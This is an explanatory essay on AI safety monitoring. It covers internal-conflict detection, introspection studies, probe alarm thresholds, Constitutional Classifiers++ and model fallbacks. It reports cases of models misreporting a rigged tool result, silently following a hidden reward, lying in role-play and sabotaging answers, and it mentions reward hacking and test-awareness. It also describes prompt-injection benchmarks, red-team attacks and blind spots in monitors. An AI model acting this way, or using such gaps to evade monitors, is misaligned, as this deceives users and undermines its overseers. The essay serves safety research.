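One of the two main interpretations of the emotional side of thrashing is that the emotion readings are part of a functional conflict. Repeated failure to produce the intended answer would then create an internal state that influences what the model does next, much as frustration can make a person persist or give up. In some cases, negative emotion readings rose before undesirable behaviour such as reward hacking, which fits this interpretation but is only a correlation. To show that the emotion features influence thrashing, researchers would need to suppress them and check whether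 this changed how quickly the model recovered.

The other interpretation is that the model has learned how people describe distress. Its training data includes many examples of people expressing exasperation when they keep making the same mistake, so agitated text is a likely continuation. The features might then represent the emotion that suits the text, as they would for a character in a story. This explains why the readings rose after the first wrong answer. It is less clear why the panic feature was active in chains that expressed no distress, although the model could still be representing a situation that people would find stressful.

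The two interpretations are compatible, since the competition between 24 and 48 could be real even if the language about demons is borrowed from human writing. Researchers could partly separate them by comparing thrashing episodes with and without emotional language. If the readings rose equally in both, the wording couldn't be the cause. The comparison wouldn't settle whether the model experiences anything.

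In an interview before its release, one instance of Opus 4.6 called thrashing a candidate for genuinely bad experience, if the model has experiences at all, because something outside its reasoning overrides what it has computed. The argument is coherent, but it isn't independent evidence. Anthropic had given some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card, and a model could make the same argument from a written description of thrashing without observing anything about itself.

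### Translating activations into words

A probe measures only what its builders trained it to detect. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed can suggest conflicts that nobody thought to look for. Training reduces the average squared distance between an activation, h, and the version, ĥ, that the second copy of the model rebuilds from the first copy's description:

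loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance between h and the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, and a weak rival answer could be in the missing part.

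In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had calculated 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that stored answer. The researchers checked this by tracing which features influenced the output. Features for a number ending in 91 competed with one for a number ending in 92, and the features for 91 had more influence.

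The model gave the right answer here, but it misreported what the tool had returned. The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. A monitor that stopped reading just before the answer would have missed these references.

In a second case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Before it answered, the descriptions referred to the reward and to both odd and even numbers, but did not indicate which kind it would give. The researchers then replaced references to reward in the descriptions with references to penalty, and used the second copy to turn these edits into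 a steering direction. Steering along this direction produced more odd answers than steering along a random one. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice, although the researchers note that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

The descriptions also contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with further training. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across nearby tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, and they have no direct way to verify a claim that the model was weighing two answers.

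Sampling activations at random tokens could also miss a brief conflict between answers. To measure whether a model suspected that it was being tested, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript. In the blackmail test, this found fewer cases than reading the model's text, because the suspicion appeared in only a small part of a long response. Even the tokens next to the written suspicion often gave no sign of it.

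Describing every token would reduce this risk but use far too much compute for live use. A single description can be several hundred tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply could take hundreds of thousands. The method is better suited to audits, where researchers can use it to look for signals worth measuring. They could then train probes for those signals and run them on every request, since probes need little compute.

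### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it feels torn between two answers would take much less compute than translating its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their method. A follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so it may report a conflict that it didn't represent when it answered. The model may also answer dishonestly. Both problems should be smaller with an autoencoder, because its first copy of the model works from a single activation and training rewards it for including what that activation contains. The researchers present this partly as speculation.

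Self-reports are useful only if they depend on the model's internal state. Lindsey (2026) tested whether they do in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using concept injection. Researchers add the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. The concept doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't identify it from the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, but Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

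Another of Lindsey's experiments involves something closer to a conflict between answers. In it, some models could use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from text that researchers had inserted into their reply. A model with this ability could in principle notice that it meant to write 24 but wrote 48. The thrashing transcripts don't demonstrate this ability, because both numbers appear in the written reasoning and the model could have noticed the mistake by reading it.

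A model's written answers can also contradict its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote that nothing had happened. But the logit lens, a technique that converts intermediate activations into word probabilities, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. Asking the model would have missed this conflict between its internal signal and its answer.

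Adding accurate information about how models might introspect to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6%, so the model hadn't just become more willing to answer yes. It also recovered more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely, so even with the better prompt the model recovered about a third of the possible information.

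Newer evidence makes these results harder to interpret. In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. Some of the models' denials of having mental states may also come from the identity they learn in training. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection, but the most plausible candidates are leading companies' models, which outsiders can't examine directly. He therefore argues that researchers with access must show that those models are different.

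Even a correct self-report may not require introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. For example, a model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic writing, but anyone else who read the text could do the same.

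Self-reports can also fail to match behaviour. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model's reports of which tasks it preferred were largely consistent but, among harmless tasks, only weakly predicted which ones it chose. A model's reports of internal conflict could likewise be consistent but have little connection to the competition between possible answers that determines its output.

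Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a foreign signal, which may be quite different from detecting that two of its own candidate answers are competing. Researchers could test this more directly by creating conflicts, for example with the rigged tool or a deliberately mislabelled problem. They would ask the model about competing answers before it replied, then compare its report with a probe's reading and with the judgement of a second model given only the text. If the second model did just as well, it could be used instead, which would avoid relying on the first model's honesty. To be worth using, self-reports would also have to outperform the probe, which needs only one projection per reading.

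## Turning an internal score into an alarm

A probe takes so little compute that a company could run one on every request it receives. At that scale, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and an operator has to choose one and accept its errors.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and in 1,000 of them the model is about to comply with something it represents as harmful. A detector catches 70% of these cases and flags 5% of the rest:

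true alerts = 1,000 × 0.70 = 700

false alerts = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

Only 1.4% of the 50,650 alerts are correct. A stricter threshold might catch 40% of the real cases and flag 0.1% of the others. It would produce 400 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so 29% of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss 600 real cases instead of 300.

The better threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If each alert triggers a few seconds of extra reasoning by the model, 50,650 alerts might be acceptable. If a person spends five minutes on each, that many alerts would take more than 4,200 hours, compared with about 117 hours for the stricter threshold.

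The general relationship is:

true alerts : false alerts = (real cases : other cases) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The last factor is 14 for the looser threshold and 400 for the stricter one. Raising the looser threshold's detection rate from 70% to 100% would only increase its factor from 14 to 20, so a detector of rare events gains much more from a lower false-alarm rate. The result also depends on how common conflicts are in ordinary traffic, which is unclear. If they were as rare as answer thrashing in Anthropic's training transcripts, at about 100 per million, only 4% of the stricter threshold's alerts would be real.

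### What a good ranking can hide

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one real case and one harmless case, but a strict alarm depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every real case and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks good, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless cases catches no real cases because they all score below it.

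Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something close to this in real data. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used activations, and a joint monitor that used both. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration cases, with a false-alarm limit of 5% or 10%. If future cases resembled the calibration cases, Gao could be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate for each threshold would stay within its limit.

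One setting uses requests labelled high-stakes or low-stakes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). In another, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The other two involve agents. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Just after the agent receives the hidden instructions, the monitor reads Qwen2.5-7B's activations and predicts whether the agent will comply. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

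| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detection at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal prediction, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, activation at the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
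| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation at the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

Gao had required 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor reached it, for different reasons in each setting. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, which forced the threshold up to the highest score among them. The actual false-alarm rate was far below the 5% budget, so a larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. For refusal prediction, the calibration set was large enough, but the scores of the two groups overlapped too much. Dropping the 95% confidence requirement raised the activation monitor's detection at the 5% budget only from 71.9% to 74.8%.

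The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. It also flagged none of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, so the threshold was above every score in the test. Comparing this result with the AUROC is somewhat unfair, because the agent attempted each case ten times. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. But the operator would have to respond to alarms on whole cases, and the AUROC doesn't show that the monitor raised none.

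At the 10% budget, two of the AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem, raising false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. For the 18.7% result, Gao calculated that a rate at least this high would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that raised the scores of safe attempts.

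Overall rates can also average over large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, every true detection on AgentDojo came from tasks involving Slack. The text monitor raised false alarms in 14.3% of the Slack cases, compared with 2.7% overall.

The alarm with the higher AUROC can detect fewer cases at the allowed false-alarm rate, so training for AUROC can even make an alarm worse. In another test on refusal prediction, Gao trained a probe to do well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't a reliable fix.

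The audit has limits, most of which Gao states. The analyses of high-stakes requests and refusals were retrospective. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, although the joint monitor still detected 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget after Gao removed the overlapping requests. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. Gao chose the settings individually, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao also didn't measure the cost of reviewing alerts or whether acting on them prevented harm.

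### How repeated checks add up

An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance at each check is p, the chance of no alarm is 1 − p. If the checks are independent, the chance of no alarm in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 checks, the chance is 64%. To keep it at 5% for a ten-check task, the false alarm rate for each check would have to be about 0.5%.

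Real checks are rarely independent, since an odd but harmless task may score high at every step. If each of ten checks raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless tasks, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, when all the checks flag the same tasks, to 50%, when no two checks flag the same task. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per check how many tasks the monitor will interrupt. A better method is to find the highest score each harmless task reaches and use those scores to set the threshold.

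Gao used this method on AgentDojo. At the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 36% of positive cases with one attempt per case, but only 5% with ten. The 36% is imprecise because the single-attempt version had only 14 positive cases, but a developer still can't take a threshold from one setup and use it in the other. The same applies to a conflict detector that reads every token of a reply, because a 1,000-token reply gives it 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm.

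### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a threshold will flag no more than 5% of harmless cases. The most cautious option is to collect m harmless cases and raise an alarm only for scores above the highest of them. The threshold is too low if all m cases happen to come from the lowest-scoring 95% of harmless cases. For a single case, the chance of this is 0.95, and for m independent cases it is 0.95ᵐ. The operator needs that chance to be at most 5%:

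0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 cases, or 29 for a 10% limit. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, uses the same formula and gives a minimum of 299 for a 1% limit. The 0.1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example would require 2,995.

On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless calibration cases, too few for either budget. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been true but misleading.

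An alarm set with the minimum of 59 harmless cases may not be useful, because the threshold is the highest harmless score and one unusual request can push it above the scores of most real cases. A larger set allows a lower threshold. With 372 harmless cases for refusal prediction, for example, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score at the 5% budget. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one.

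The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases for AgentDojo, more than three times the minimum for the 10% budget, but the false-alarm rate still reached 18.7%. The factory-inspection paper recommends considering recalibration when the detector, camera or production process changes. The same precaution could make sense for a language model when its version, system prompt or set of tools changes.

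### Whether activations add information

A model's activations may seem to contain information that its text doesn't. In principle, they add nothing for an observer who has the model's weights and everything in its context. The model computes its activations, A, from the visible input, O, by a fixed procedure. Anyone who knows O can run the same procedure and get A. If Y is the property to predict, then:

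I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here I is mutual information, and the equation means that once O is known, learning A doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Y. Gao calls this the information ceiling. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had similarly proved that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, contain no more information about a word's grammatical role than the original sentence does.

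But the ceiling assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, an encrypted message that only one key could make readable contains as much information as the decrypted version. An observer with limited computing power may be unable to decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. Under that definition, processing can create usable information. A model's activations may therefore let a small probe find something that a text classifier could find only with much more computation or training data.

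The advantage of reading activations over classifying text should be greatest for properties of the model itself. Whether a request is dangerous depends mostly on the request, but whether a particular model is about to comply also depends on how its developer trained it. A text classifier would have to learn from examples how that model responds, while the model's activations may already indicate whether it will comply.

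The practical test is whether activations improve on a good text monitor. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure what a representation adds beyond a chosen baseline. Gao made a similar comparison using detection rates. At the 5% budget, adding activations raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals, but it didn't help on AgentDojo. The gain for high-stakes requests is large partly because the baseline was weak. The text monitor there used only features of the wording, while in the other settings it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model.

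Even without a gain in accuracy, activations might be worth using because reading them takes very little time. In Gao's timing test, capturing one layer caused no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it processed eight together. Developers should still compare a conflict detector with a text classifier. If the wording of a request predicts the detector's alarms equally well, they could use the text classifier, which doesn't need access to the model's internals.

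### When the inputs change

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a probe transfers from invented examples to more realistic ones. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples, some of them high-stakes, meaning the model's response could have serious real-world consequences. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical conversations and posts about mental health.

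The best probe design had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. If 1,000 of a million requests were high-stakes, the probe would raise 10,420 alerts at these rates, of which 430 would be correct.

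Some of the mistakes came from individual words. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Respectable language made the probe less likely to flag a prompt, as with one that advocated "responsible money laundering". A classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on the training data, so the probe could have learned vocabulary instead of stakes. But it did far better than a word-based classifier on the outside datasets, so it must have learned more than vocabulary.

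The scores also can't serve as probabilities. On most of the outside datasets, the probes rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did, and the size of the error varied between datasets. A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may therefore be wrong for another. Training on as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting improved the probes.

Google DeepMind had similar problems when it built probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on kinds of input that were missing or rare in the training data. Length was the hardest change for the older designs. The training prompts were short, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a request placed before, after or among large amounts of code.

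| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention, a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Sum of the highest token scores from 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
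| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt almost erases the signal from a short harmful request. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens can cause a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers took a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest average in their further experiments. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

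The chosen probe also missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and a larger share of those that an attacker model had rewritten as stories. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 11.5% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so security professionals would probably get far more false alarms than other users.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by weighting each kind of mistake according to how bad they judged it: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of only 1. With that version, the same probe design flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. Many of their results have wide error bars, and they monitored only the input, not the model's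 reply. Still, their findings have informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

A conflict score would be exposed to these problems twice, because it combines two readings.

### Labels for conflict

Researchers need labelled cases to set thresholds and measure detection rates. A person can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, though people often disagree. When McKenzie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, two annotators agreed on whether a case was high-stakes 78% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on a dataset with many cultural references. The researchers also discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which probably made their tests easier than real traffic. Still, the annotators could see everything they needed to judge, and the labels didn't depend on which model would answer.

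A conflict label is a claim about what happened inside one model on one input. A model that complies with a harmful request is in conflict only if it represented the request as harmful, and its reply may look the same whether or not it did.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a closely related problem. A deception label requires a claim about what a model believes and intends. Several of the same obstacles apply to conflict labels, even though they don't require a claim about intent.

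In one role-play test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its character's rigid posture and hidden rush of adrenaline, as a novelist would. If the model treats the scene as fiction, the lie may not conflict with anything it represents as true.

Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept to that identity under questioning. They think the prompt may really have changed its belief. So if Gemini gives its real name in one conversation and "Qwen" in another, that doesn't show that the two answers were competing in either conversation.

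The researchers also describe a case that looks much more like a conflict. A user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between refusing and following the instruction. The explanation is the main evidence for that interpretation, because if Gemma had given only the wrong letter, it might simply have been unable to answer correctly.

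If researchers label cases using a model's explanations or chain of thought, they will label every conflict the model doesn't mention as harmless. A detector that only recognised written doubt would then do well on the test. Labelling cases by their probe readings would be circular. If a conflict is defined as a high harmfulness reading with a low refusal reading, a detector built from those two readings will score perfectly whether or not the probes measure harmfulness and refusal.

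A better option is to create conflicts deliberately. Researchers could take a model that normally refuses a request, suppress its refusal direction until it complies, and check by a separate method that it still represents the request as harmful. They would then know much more about what caused the mismatch, although artificial conflicts may differ from natural ones.

To label natural cases, researchers could weaken each signal separately. If weakening one makes the model refuse and weakening the other makes it comply more readily, both were influencing the output. Anthropic's experiment with two-choice questions provides part of this evidence, since turning down a refusal feature restored the correct answers. Such tests are slow, but they could produce a small, reliable set of labels, especially if they didn't use the detector's own directions.

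Cases without conflict should be easier to collect. If conflicts are rare, a few thousand ordinary requests will contain almost none, and any that do appear will mostly raise the threshold. The detector would then miss more conflicts, but its false-alarm rate would barely change. Developers could therefore set a false-alarm limit long before they knew what share of real conflicts the detector caught.

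Developers would also have to repeat much of the work for each model. Smith and colleagues warn that a test designed for one model may not work on another, because the second may interpret the same prompt differently. Retraining a model can also remove a conflict or create a new one, so developers would have to check the conflict labels again, whereas a dataset of harmful requests remains useful after retraining.

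## Sending flagged cases to a second checker

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. A false alarm then uses some computing time, and the user may not notice it. The second check can be slower and more accurate because it runs on only a small share of traffic.

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless cases and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The pipeline's false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Detection rates also multiply. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful cases and the second confirms 90% of those, the pipeline catches about 88%. The 2% that the first stage misses never reach the second. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, so that it misses few harmful cases, and rely on the second stage to clear the harmless ones.

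### Cheap first stages

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested first stages that reuse computation the main model has already done. They worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family and tried to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The cost of a two-stage system is:

total cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

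A linear probe that tracked a moving average of its token scores performed better than a separate classifier that used about 2% of the main model's compute, but worse than one that used about 9%. The researchers put the probe's compute at about 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the model's design is confidential. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. A classifier made by retraining only the model's last layer used about 4% and did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. Using the moving-average probe and the retrained layer as first stages reduced the whole system's compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

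The two stages together sometimes slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, which can happen when the stages make different mistakes. At a low threshold, the first stage passes on nearly all the harmful prompts but screens out some harmless ones that the strong classifier would have flagged. An attacker could reverse that advantage by finding harmful prompts that the first stage reliably scores as harmless, since the strong classifier would never see them. The researchers hadn't tested their detectors against people trying to defeat them.

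### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that did go through such testing. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, from which Anthropic generates training examples.

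The first stage is a linear probe that runs on every exchange while the model writes. At each token, it takes the activations from all layers, joined into one list. Its output is a logit, a score that is 0 when the estimated chance of harm is 50% and rises with that chance. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. Even with every layer, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

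Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so the researchers averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, well on the harmless side. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average:

new average = α × latest logit + (1 − α) × old average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older tokens lose influence. This version stores one number between tokens, while a window would have to store the last 16 scores.

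Training is harder than it sounds because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers avoid this by weighting the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, at each token t:

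weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens

Here z_t is the smoothed logit, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In an exchange with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the last gets almost 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.17, compared with 2.07 for a plain average, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.10, compared with 0.74. This heavier penalty for false alarms suits a monitor that works during the reply, because a single false alarm can cut off the rest of it.

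When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This classifier reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −2 give a combined score of 0.75, while 3 and −5 give −0.6. If the refusal threshold were 0, the classifier could clear this exchange only with a strongly negative logit.

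### What the second stage achieved

The researchers ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without changing the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the researchers measured it on all traffic, so some of those flags may have been correct.

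The researchers compared this system with three earlier ones. They paid outsiders to look for attacks on all four, and counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
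| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe accounts for a factor of about eight. In the earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055. The rest of the saving came earlier, and much of it was unrelated to escalation, since updating the second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three.

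The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns. The result does support the claim that the final system held up well under roughly 1,700 hours of effort while using much less compute. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The paid campaign against the earlier two-stage system hadn't found such an attack either, but experts outside the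 campaign did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The system using the probe refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A developer with plenty of computing power and little tolerance for refusals might reasonably prefer two separate classifiers.

### Why the two stages make different mistakes

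Averaging two scores helps most when their errors are unrelated. If the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This removes 25% of the variance at a correlation of 0.5, but only 5% at 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attack campaigns. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings did with each other. Noise in the probe probably doesn't fully explain the lower correlation, because the probe alone almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, and combining the two let through fewer attacks than either one alone or the pair of separate classifiers. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same test set, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but an equal mix did almost as well.

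This is probably because the detectors work from different material. The two separate classifiers are both language models that process the text from scratch, so wording that misleads one will often mislead the other. The probe is a much simpler classifier, but it uses the activations of a larger model writing the reply. It can pick up information that a small model wouldn't extract from the text, and it can fail on unusual activations that don't affect a text classifier. However, all the detectors were trained on examples made under the same constitution, so they probably share any gaps in it.

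According to the same paper, OpenAI also runs a fast classifier before one that uses more compute, but the first classifier only checks whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. It flags harmless biology questions by design, and the second classifier has to separate them from the harmful ones.

### Handing the request to another model

A flag can also change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate classifiers to screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. A flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. These switches, called fallbacks, happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

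A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful without checking whether the alarm was right. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, and a malicious user gets help from a weaker model. This suits risks that grow with a model's ability, but it suits conflict less well, because a weaker model could just as easily comply with something it represents as harmful. Opus has its own safeguards, though, so a request can still pass through a second set of checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes further fallbacks from Opus 5 and 5.5.

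Even this gentler response caused problems when the classifiers flagged too many requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The new classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. Fallbacks also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't always tell which model they were measuring, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

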